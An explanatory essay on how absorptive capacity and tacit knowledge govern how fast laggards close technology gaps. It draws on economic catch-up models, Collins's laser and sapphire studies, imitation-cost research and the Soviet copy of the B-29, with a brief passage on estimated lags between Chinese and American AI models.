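# Absorptive capacity and how fast shared know-how closes a technology gap

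## What a technology gap is and what it takes to learn from a leader

The frontier of a technology is the best version in use anywhere at a given date. The leader is the party that has it, and a laggard is a party trying to catch up with the leader. Either may be a country, a firm or a laboratory, and the distance between them is a technology gap. Laggards usually catch up by buying machines, licensing designs, hiring engineers, reading journals, accepting aid from allies and stealing, rather than by reinventing everything themselves. Even rich countries rely largely on technology from abroad. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding 2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, cites an estimate that 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in the high-income countries of the OECD came from knowledge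 that originated abroad.

Some recipients of a leader's technology have caught up in a few years, while others have hardly gained at all. It is therefore useful to ask how much sooner a transfer would let a recipient catch up. This depends at least as much on the recipient as on what exactly the leader shares.

### What a leader can hand over

Transfers come in several forms, and a recipient learns something different from each.

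- A finished example proves that the thing can exist, and engineers can measure it, weigh it and take it apart. They still have to work out how to manufacture the parts, in what order and to what tolerance.
- Documents set out what the leader's engineers managed to write down.
- Equipment lets the recipient start producing before it understands why the process works, for as long as nothing breaks or changes.
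- People who have done the work can answer questions that nobody thought to write an answer to.

Know-how is knowledge of how to make a technology work, as distinct from owning the technology. Codified knowledge is the part that people can write down, such as in drawings, papers, code or recipes. Tacit knowledge is the part they hold as skill and practice, which newcomers usually learn from someone who has it or by doing the work. The standard example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that laboratories in the 1970s struggled to build from published papers. Ding argues that countries also find it hard to absorb foreign innovations without the tacit knowledge that grew up around the technology where it was first developed.

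A recipient of either kind of know-how also needs complementary inputs, such as materials, machine tools, chips or electricity, before it can build anything. An engineer can learn from perfect drawings for a jet engine, but cannot build the engine without the right alloys.

### Absorptive capacity

A recipient's ability to learn from a leader is called absorptive capacity, a term from the management scholars Cohen and Levinthal. Their 1990 paper, *Absorptive Capacity*, defines it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They start from the psychology of individual learning, in which people store new facts by linking them to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal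 learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who met LISP as their first, because the Pascal group already understood what the programming concepts meant.

The step from individuals to firms rests on a claim about research and development (R&D), which Cohen and Levinthal first modelled formally in a 1989 paper. A firm's own research produces new findings, and it also buys the ability to use other people's. In simplified notation, a firm's technical knowledge is

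$$K = R + \gamma(R)\,E$$

where $R$ is the knowledge from its own research, $E$ is the outside knowledge within its reach (rivals' leaked findings, university science, suppliers' advice), and $\gamma(R)$ is the fraction of $E$ that it can use. That fraction rises with $R$. A leader that shares its know-how raises $E$. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, the laggard gains next to nothing however generous the gift.

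How much prior research a firm needs depends on the knowledge it wants to use. If anybody can use that knowledge without special training, the firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. According to Cohen and Levinthal, the firm's own research matters more when learning is harder, as it is when the knowledge is complex, when each finding builds on earlier ones, when the field moves fast, when the source did not develop the knowledge for the firm's particular problems, and when little of it is explicit and codified.

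Their evidence is indirect. Nobody can directly observe a firm absorbing knowledge, so they looked at research spending. If absorptive capacity matters, firms should do more research where useful outside knowledge is abundant but hard to learn. They tested this on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in 1975–1977, using basic science to represent knowledge that is hard to apply and applied science to represent knowledge that is closer to ready to use. R&D spending rose with the relevance of basic science but not with that of applied science (coefficients of 0.189 and −0.080 in one estimate), and the difference held under all three estimation methods. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even appeared to spend more on research where rivals' findings leaked out more easily, although economists had usually expected leakage to discourage research because it lets competitors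 free-ride. This is decent support for the idea that firms do research partly to learn, but it doesn't measure how much any firm learned.

That weakness has persisted. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review written twenty years after the 1990 paper, found a large literature on the results of absorptive capacity but much less on how it emerges from the actions of individuals and organisations, which remained unclear. The concept is useful for predicting which of two recipients will learn faster, but poor for predicting by how many years.

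Cohen and Levinthal think a laggard can buy the capacity it lacks, but only to a limited extent. Hiring helps, but they cite findings of considerable delays before new technical staff become useful, especially staff who work on products and processes. Much of what newcomers need to know is tacit knowledge about the firm itself, including its routines and particular needs. Cohen and Levinthal also describe a trap they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to see which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest again, while the cost of getting back in rises. On this account, a laggard that relies on gifts of know-how and closes its own laboratories will get less out of each successive gift.

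### Two ways to date a gap

People usually state a technology gap in months or years, but the figure can mean either of two things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes them. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now, and "lag" without qualification means this gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier.

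If progress is smooth, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps cover the same technical ground. The backward-looking gap is the time the leader took to cross it, and the forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need. A laggard that copies quickly can be ten years behind but only four years from today's frontier, while one that lacks a complementary input can be one year behind but three years away. Shared know-how affects the forward-looking gap, since the time the leader took is already fixed. By the time the laggard reaches today's frontier, the leader will normally have moved further ahead.

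Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of a gap can differ widely, as a case from July 2026 shows. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi-K3, a large language model. Looking backward, scaling01 put Kimi-K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many separate tests. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the American company Anthropic had launched in April. Extending Moonshot's own trend gave 8.6 months after that launch, and extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave 11 months. Counted from July, the wait was roughly five to eight months. These are one analyst's estimates. The backward figure rests on a preliminary score for Kimi-K3, and the forward figures also depend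 on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on the trends staying linear.

### The Nelson-Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966) set out the standard model of catching up in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, with American farmers in mind. Better-educated farmers adopted productive innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps argued that they did so because they could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones, while farmers who got little out of the technical journals were prudent to wait and see how the innovations worked for their neighbours.

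Their first attempt assumed a fixed lag: practice today equals the best available technique of $w$ years ago, and education shortens $w$. They found this unsatisfactory, partly because a bigger backlog of profitable techniques ought to make people adopt faster. In their second model, which is the one later economists took up, the speed of improvement depends on the size of the gap. Let $T$ be the level of the frontier, which grows at a steady rate $g$, and let $A$ be the level the laggard has reached. Then

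$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,(T - A)$$

The catch-up rate $c$ is the share of the remaining gap that the laggard closes in a year. Nelson and Phelps made it depend on education. More broadly, absorptive capacity enters the model through $c$.

A laggard that starts far behind has a large gap to feed on and grows fast. As the gap shrinks, so does the yearly gain, until the laggard is growing at exactly the frontier's rate $g$ and gets no closer. At that point $c(T-A) = gA$, which rearranges to

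$$A = \frac{c}{c+g}\,T$$

The lag in years follows from asking when the frontier was at that level, and comes to $\ln(1+g/c)/g$. Some worked values:

| Frontier growth $g$ | Catch-up rate $c$ | Laggard settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4% a year | two thirds of the frontier | about 20 years |
| 2% a year | 8% a year | four fifths | about 11 years |
| 2% a year | 16% a year | eight ninths | about 6 years |
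| 10% a year | 8% a year | four ninths | about 8 years |

Doubling the catch-up rate from 4 to 8 percent cuts the lag by nine years, and doubling it again cuts only five more. A faster flow of know-how narrows the gap, but no finite rate closes it unless the frontier stops moving. Between the second row and the last, the frontier speeds up from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the same laggard ends up much further behind in level but fewer years behind. So in a fast-moving field, a laggard can be only a few years behind the leader and still be able to do much less.

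Suppose the laggard in the first row receives everything the leader has, all at once, and can use it, so that $A$ jumps to equal $T$. Its catch-up rate $c$ stays at 4 percent. After ten years it has fallen to 85 percent of the frontier and is 8 years behind. After twenty years it is 13 years behind, on its way back to 20. In the model, then, the gap stays smaller permanently only if $c$ rises. This probably understates the benefit of a single transfer, because it holds $c$ fixed. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that understanding new knowledge depends on what one already knows, a large transfer should also raise $c$, at least for a recipient that keeps doing its own research.

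Nelson and Phelps called their models partial and "excessively simple". The laggard in them invents nothing and pays nothing to copy, and the frontier advances for reasons outside the model. The most important assumption here, implicit in the equation, is that the laggard's growth rate rises without limit as it falls further behind. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives that rate as $c(T/A - 1)$. Even a very weak laggard therefore grows as fast as the frontier once the gap is wide enough.

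### Laggards that fall away

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, the draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, asked what happens without that guarantee. They compared the Nelson-Phelps equation with a close relative, the logistic form, in which the laggard's growth rate from borrowing is

$$c\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right)$$

The two formulas give nearly the same numbers close to the frontier but differ far from it, because the logistic expression can never exceed $c$. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest this limit arises because distant technologies are harder to adopt, for instance when they suit an economy with a quite different mix of labour and capital. Under the logistic formula, with the frontier growing at 2 percent a year, a laggard with $c$ at 4 percent settles at half of the frontier instead of two thirds, and one with $c$ at 8 percent settles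 at three quarters. A laggard with $c$ at 1.5 percent grows by at most 1.5 percent a year, so its level relative to the frontier shrinks towards zero. To avoid this, a laggard that also invents needs its rate of invention plus its $c$ to exceed the leader's growth rate.

Benhabib and Spiegel then fitted a general equation that contains both forms to the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using average years of schooling to measure capacity. Their estimates favoured the logistic form. In the draft, they predicted that a country with less than 1.78 years of schooling per adult over 25 in 1960 would grow more slowly than the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below that threshold, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

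That is a good hit rate, but the threshold estimate is shaky. Benhabib and Spiegel could calculate a threshold only when they left the constant term out of the equation; with it included, the estimates implied no threshold. When they added controls such as climate, life expectancy and openness to trade, the direct effect of schooling was no longer statistically significant. Countries with very little schooling in 1960 were also short of many other things, and it is hard to tell from a comparison across countries which shortage held them back.

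Still, research on a narrower channel supports the same conclusion. Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, studied technology transfer by American multinationals to 40 countries between 1966 and 1994. The transfer raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and a host country needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit. Bloom, Canning and Sevilla (2002), in *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth*, found strong evidence that technology spreads to lagging countries, and also that productivity differences persist in the long run. They attribute these differences more to geography and institutions than to any failure to learn.

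### Backwardness and social capability

An older tradition treats being behind as an advantage. Benhabib and Spiegel credit this catch-up hypothesis to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Ding uses Gerschenkron's phrase "advantages of backwardness" for cases where laggards spread a new technology through their economies faster than the pioneers did. The Nelson-Phelps equation expresses the catch-up hypothesis mathematically. In the logistic version, laggards catch up fastest when they are moderately far behind, and a laggard can be too far behind to benefit.

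Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why a laggard can improve faster than a leader. When a leader replaces an old machine, the new one is better by however much knowledge has advanced since the leader bought the old one. A laggard's machines were already obsolete when it installed them, so replacing them with the best current model brings a bigger improvement. That improvement shrinks as the gap closes, so catching up slows down.

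But Abramovitz thought backwardness usually had causes that would also hamper a country's copying. He called what was missing "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky's work on Japan. He used it to mean technical competence together with political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions, especially experience in running and financing large enterprises. He wrote that a country's potential for rapid growth is strongest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that no one knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it. The concept is broader than absorptive capacity but has the same defect, because an observer can always find either one after the fact in the countries that succeeded.

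His evidence covers labour productivity in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries that started lowest grew fastest almost without exception (a rank correlation of −0.97), and the spread among the 15 followers fell from half of their average level to 15 percent of it. He noted that measurement error somewhat inflates the correlation but not the fall in spread. He also warned that his sample was biased, because every country in it had by then succeeded in industrialising. The followers converged on one another, but after more than a century their average distance from the leader, the United States, was about the same as at the start. This is roughly what a Nelson-Phelps steady gap would look like, although two world wars and a depression contributed a good deal to it. Between 1938 and 1950 alone, the average gap widened by 39 percent.

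The exception was the quarter-century after the Second World War, when western Europe and Japan quickly narrowed the gap with the United States. Abramovitz attributes this to several conditions coinciding for once. The backlog of unused American methods was unusually large, and the followers by then had the education and experience of large-scale industry to use them. Open trade, plentiful labour and heavy investment let them do so fast. In his account, a country's potential to catch up and how fast it realises that potential have largely separate causes.

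He also attributed America's long lead partly to its large markets, abundant capital and plentiful raw materials, which the most productive techniques of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries required. This reason has little to do with learning, since a smaller country might fully understand American mass production and still lack the customers to make it profitable.

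## The TEA laser and the measured cost of copying

Studying one piece of laboratory equipment shows what a learner is missing more clearly than comparing countries does. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed British physicists trying to build a TEA laser.

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". A gas laser draws its energy from an electrical discharge through gas. Physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure to get more power, but at higher pressures the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis. It kept the device secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for instruments that any laser laboratory already had. Anyone who had built the simpler version could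 build another in a few days. So the British laboratories had the complementary inputs they needed. They could also easily tell whether they had succeeded, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

### Seven British laboratories

In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the announcement, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories the technique had come from. By then the literature was considerable, and about thirteen papers a quarter cited the original article.

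Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. He mapped twelve such links, four of which involved somebody moving for an extended period. Even after a visit, laboratories often failed and went back with more questions. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

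Contact with a working laboratory often supplied details that looked trivial. In the Physics Today interview, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor that has to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Visitors saw the metal frame that held it there and built one like it. Readers working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting lead too long, and the lead's inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working.

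In another case the learners were too careful. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimated that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this point alone.

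One British group, outside the original seven, built what it took to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but the copy didn't work and the group gave up without finding out why. The experts had no complete list of the necessary conditions to give them. One of the developers told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, which contradicted each other. Another physicist said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. Without a complete list, a builder relies on habits that once produced a working laser, and his next copy may differ in some respect that he never thought to control.

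The number of visits a laboratory needed also depended partly on what its staff already knew, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. The strongest British laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, was no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, although its staff had apparently not thought of the simpler design.

Not all of this is evidence for tacit knowledge, because some of the scientists deliberately withheld information. Collins reports that the early articles served mainly to claim priority, and some physicists thought they would mislead a builder more than help. One scientist said he told visitors the truth, but "not the whole truth". Concealment therefore caused some of the failures, and a leader who wanted to share could have prevented them. In 2021, however, Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, which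 is hard to reconcile with his 1974 account. He also admitted that he had picked a case unusually well suited to his argument, a new experimental field in which few people had learned the relevant skills as students.

### The sapphire measurements

In a later case, the know-how took much longer to spread. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been measuring the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, which indicates how long a crystal keeps ringing once set vibrating. Designers of gravitational wave detectors wanted high-Q mirrors because such mirrors add less noise. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), the Moscow group had for about twenty years reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until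 the summer of 1999.

A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team spent three more weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and reached a Q of about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had told them. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after working together for some 90 hours in a week, they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, with an American crystal and no Russian present.

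The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. The Glasgow team had been using steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and pumped the chamber down for half as long, which left time for more attempts. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team said the main thing they learned was patience. They had been accepting a value once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

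Some of this was already in print. Braginsky's book, published in English in 1985, mentions that a fatty film such as pork fat is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram with a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take for a schematic. Western physicists could have seen both details without realising how much they mattered.

The twenty-year delay exaggerates the effect of tacit knowledge, which Collins blames for only part of it. Western physicists also had little contact with Moscow during the Cold War and could not rule out that the group there had special crystals. Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had replicated the result independently, using tungsten wire. For the Glasgow team, contact passed on technique and also convinced them that the result was real and worth more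 weeks of failure.

### Can tacit knowledge be written down?

The length of a lead and the need for grease are easy to put in a sentence. A sceptic can therefore object that tacit knowledge is only knowledge that nobody has yet bothered to write down, and that a generous leader could solve the problem with a longer manual. Collins concedes part of this. He distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists through personal contact:

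- Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience occurs when expert and learner concentrate on different variables, so that the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or feeling, but not by words or pictures, such as how much grease is enough.
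- Unrecognised knowledge consists of things the expert does without realising that they matter.
- Uncognised knowledge consists of abilities, like forming sentences in one's native language, that people exercise without knowing how they do it.

A longer manual would supply concealed knowledge. It would also help with mismatched salience if its author could guess what readers would get wrong. It could not contain unrecognised knowledge, because its author would not know there was anything to write down. Much of the laser know-how was probably unrecognised until somebody worked out why the lead mattered.

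Collins tells experimenters that they need not wait for him to settle his argument with those he calls reductionists, who expect science to explain every human ability eventually. He argues that, for the foreseeable future, whatever people can put into words will rest on abilities that nobody fully understands. And as long as science keeps moving, there will be new experiments that even the people performing them only partly understand. In 1974 he had gone further and argued that some tacit rules may be impossible in principle to formulate. His example was the symbol *x* in algebra. No list of its correct uses, however long, gives a rule that covers the next one.

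The laser and the sapphire do little to support that stronger claim. Collins says that uncognised knowledge played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared a broad scientific language. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, places an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals, and Taber's (2013) review gives as an example the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories. Pinch (2013) questions whether some of Collins's empirical examples support his conclusions. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to protect professional autonomy, so experts may gain from insisting that nobody can write down what they do.

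Even if people can eventually write down everything about a technology, the time this takes affects how fast others catch up. People first have to discover which details matter, and they know least about that when the technology is new. By 1974 the TEA laser was becoming better documented. One recent article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, the laboratory began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

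### What transfer and imitation cost

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of this kind of learning in industry. He counted the resources that firms needed to move a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another, including engineers' time, training and start-up losses, but not the machines themselves. The figures usually cited from his study cover 26 projects in chemicals, petroleum refining and machinery. Transfer accounted for an average of 19 percent of a project's total cost, with a range from 2 to 59 percent.

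Transfer cost less when the technology had already gone through a start-up elsewhere, and when the recipient had manufacturing experience. The first finding fits Collins's account, since people who have seen the problems at one plant know better what to tell the staff at the next. However, the conditions were favourable, because the owner of the technology wanted the transfer to work and Teece's definition covers only transfers that did.

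In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) compared the cost of imitating 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery with what the innovators had spent. On average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long, though individual products varied widely. In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, which they attributed largely to the innovator's specialised experience with related products.

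The 65 percent covers everything from applied research to building the plant and launching the product, so it does not measure the cost of missing know-how alone. A rival who understood the product perfectly would still have had to pay for the plant. Subtracting Teece's 19 percent from it would not show what a willing teacher is worth, because the 19 percent is a share of the recipient's project and the 65 percent is a share of the innovator's original spending. Evidence in this area was also thin. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) still described economists' knowledge of how firms protect the returns from their innovations as "scattered and unsystematic".

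Rivals learn about innovations quickly. In *How Rapidly Does Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how soon rivals find out what a company is doing. They generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information on its nature and operation within about a year.

Imitation can be expensive even when the details leak early, because the rival still has to do its own development work. Mansfield's 1985 study measured how soon rivals get the information, and his 1981 study measured the time and money they then spend on copying. Suppose a firm spends five years and $10 million on a new product, and a rival learns the details a year after launch. At the average ratios, the rival then needs another three and a half years and $6.5 million. The leak saves it a year and a half of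 development and $3.5 million, but it still enters the market four and a half years after the innovator. If the details had leaked on launch day, the rival would have entered a year earlier, but its own development would have taken just as long.

Citation data also suggest that firms take longer to use knowledge than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one firm's work cites another's was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology in the same companies. Citations are only a rough sign of use, since firms can use an idea without citing it and cite one without using it. But Mansfield estimated that rivals had the details within a year, and both delays are several times longer than that.

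## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The laser builders in Collins's study had the published papers but still needed to visit someone with a working laser. The Soviet engineers who set out in 1945 to copy the Boeing B-29 Superfortress had three complete aircraft, one of which they could take apart, but no one at Boeing to ask. Their copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, flew less than two years later.

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its time. Its crew worked in pressurised compartments and aimed its gun turrets by remote control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project spent on the first atomic bombs.

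### Refused requests and emergency landings

The Soviet air force ended the war in Europe with as many as 15,000 aircraft, but Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* cites estimates that only 32 were serviceable four-engine bombers. The Soviet Union had tried to get American heavy bombers through Lend-Lease, the US programme for supplying its allies. Smithsonian magazine counts three requests, and Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions one for 120 B-29s. In 1943 Soviet officials also slipped the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft. The United States sent many medium bombers, fighters and transports but refused every request for heavy bombers.

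The B-29s then arrived by accident. On 29 July 1944, one named *Ramp Tramp* got into trouble returning from a raid on Manchuria and landed near Vladivostok. Two more, *General H. H. Arnold Special* and *Ding Hao!*, landed there in November. Salvagers also recovered the wreck of a fourth, whose crew had baled out in August. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the Pacific war, and VVS Air War's *The Soviet Union's B-29 Superfortresses* explains that its neutrality pact with Japan gave it legal grounds to intern aircraft and crews. The Soviets quietly let the crews leave through Iran in January 1945 but kept the aircraft.

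Soviet navy pilots learned to fly the B-29 *Ramp Tramp* with an English dictionary and the manuals they found aboard the bombers. The navy's enthusiastic report to Moscow described alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, radar and instruments that Soviet industry could not yet make. On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy within two years. He gave the job to Andrei Tupolev's design bureau and cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), to make room for it. Tupolev thought the idea foolhardy, but after years as Stalin's prisoner, he was in no position to refuse.

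Stalin had a sound engineering reason for insisting on an exact copy. When a designer changes one part of an aircraft, the parts that meet it usually have to change too, and every request for an exception takes time to settle.

### Taking one aircraft apart

Tupolev's bureau used each aircraft differently. Technicians dismantled *General H. H. Arnold Special* in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield that could hold it. They grounded *Ding Hao!* and kept it whole for reference. Test crews kept flying *Ramp Tramp* to gather data and train.

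The technicians measured, photographed, weighed, described and numbered each part as it came off, then passed it to a design team. According to Smithsonian magazine, they processed some 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a 2001 report on the same research, gives the same two figures, so the figure of 105,000 drawings in other accounts is probably a mix-up. About 900 factories and research institutes took part, finishing the design work in the first year and starting to produce aircraft in the second.

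Coordinating so many suppliers was difficult, so Tupolev had the government name a senior official in each ministry, often a deputy minister, to be responsible for delivering its parts. That official had to explain any late or shoddy work to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Stalin's most important secret programmes and had run the secret police. Tupolev also filled two floors of his bureau with a display of the components, each labelled with the name of the manager responsible, and installed telephone lines to the factories.

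Much of this inside account comes from Leonid Kerber, a specialist in radio and navigation instruments who worked with Tupolev and later wrote an unofficial biography of him. The account may therefore give Tupolev's management too much credit.

### What was hard to copy

The simplest-looking part of the aircraft caused some of the worst trouble. The standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that size. If the engineers had rounded up everywhere, the bomber would have been too heavy, since a 1.8 mm panel weighs 13 percent more than the original. If they had rounded down everywhere, it would have been too weak. They therefore worked out how strong each part needed to be and chose a thicker or thinner sheet accordingly, with the skin ranging from 0.8 to 1.8 mm. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent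 more than the B-29. (Smithsonian magazine reports that Tupolev decided against converting the American measurements to metric, and Air & Space Forces Magazine that his draughtsmen converted every drawing. They agree about the trouble with the sheet metal.)

Soviet engineers could measure the thickness of a B-29 panel, but they had to work out the load it was designed to carry and how much of the thickness was safety margin. They could do this only because they had designed large aircraft before.

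Materials raised a similar difficulty. Laboratories could find out what was in an alloy, but metallurgists then had to change their standard methods to produce it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially challenging.

The remote-controlled guns were the most complicated system aboard. Large openings for guns would have let the air out of the pressurised cabin, so the gunners sat at sights inside transparent blisters. Analogue computers made by General Electric aimed the turrets, and switching circuits let a gunner take over any turret he could aim properly. A team under I. I. Toropov copied the system, which Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet industry. The designers then replaced the American machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon.

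The Soviets could not copy a few parts at all. Their factories could not make tyres big enough for the landing gear, so agents bought war-surplus B-29 tyres abroad. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, adds that in 1946 the Soviet government also tried to buy wheels and brake assemblies. The request strongly suggested that the Soviets were copying the bomber, but most Western aviation experts had dismissed reports of a Soviet B-29.

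### What Soviet industry already had

The Tu-4 used a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, rather than a copy of the B-29's Wright R-3350. In the 1930s the Soviet Union had bought a licence for an earlier Wright engine, the nine-cylinder R-1820. Arkadiy Shvetsov's design bureau began working on an 18-cylinder development of it in 1938, about a year after Wright had begun the R-3350. Several of the bureau's engines were disappointing, but the line led to the ASh-73TK, which produced 2,300 horsepower, compared with 2,200 for the American engine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Tu-4 BULL*, the Soviet engine kept the B-29's turbocompressor (a pump that feeds the engine compressed air at altitude), magneto and heat-resistant bearings, so the Soviet designers took from the American engine only what their own lacked.

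Copying the B-29 took about nine years rather than two if those years of engine work are counted. Cohen and Levinthal would call what Soviet engineers learned from that work prior related knowledge, and much of it had come from the same American company.

Soviet engineers also knew American aircraft well by 1945. Lend-Lease aircraft made up about 18 percent of the Soviet air forces, according to Geust's *Aircraft Deliveries to the Soviet Union*, and Soviet institutes had studied them systematically throughout the war. Geust regards the B-29 copy as the peak of that learning. Tupolev's chief deputy, Dmitry Markov, had earlier worked on Soviet adaptations of an American Vultee design. Tupolev's own experience with big aircraft went back to the 1930s, when the Soviet Union led the world in building large bombers. Soviet factories had also shown during the war that they could mass-produce aircraft,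 building 33,000 of a single ground-attack type. But that type was simple, and the factories had trouble maintaining quality on complex aircraft.

Soviet spies probably helped too. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviets had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 before any landed in their territory, and a post-war defector claimed that Moscow had partial sets of blueprints in 1943. Tupolev's bureau had no help from Boeing, but it may have worked from more than the three aircraft.

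### How long it took

The first Tu-4 left the Kazan factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, about a month before Stalin's deadline. The table compares this schedule with Boeing's.

| Measure | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's prototype contract to the B-29's first flight | August 1940 to September 1942 | 25 months |
| Stalin's order to the Tu-4's first flight | June 1945 to May 1947 | 23 months |
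| Lag between the two first flights | September 1942 to May 1947 | 4 years 8 months |
| Newer American bombers that had flown when the Tu-4 entered service | 1949 | B-36 (August 1946), B-47 jet bomber (December 1947) |

On these dates the copy took 92 percent as long as the original, but this understates the time copying saved, because Boeing's first B-29 was a hand-built prototype, while the first Tu-4 came from the factory that went on to mass-produce it. Boeing began series manufacture only in 1943, roughly three years after the contract. The Soviet programme took around two thirds of that time, close to the average of 70 percent that Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found for imitations of ordinary industrial products.

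Copying accounted for less than half of the lag. The Soviet copy first flew 56 months after the original, and 33 of those months had passed before Stalin ordered it. The Soviets had held at least one intact B-29 for the last eleven of those 33 months. An earlier order would have reduced the lag, although Soviet industry probably could not have spared 900 factories and institutes while the country was still fighting Germany.

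The West learned that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29 on 3 August 1947, at an air display at Tushino near Moscow. Three Tu-4s flew past, and Western observers assumed they were the three missing B-29s. A fourth aircraft followed, the Tu-70, a passenger version with a new fuselage, and the observers concluded that the Soviets were building their own. They were right, but the Tu-70 was weaker proof than it looked, because Tupolev's bureau had built it using parts from the B-29 it had dismantled.

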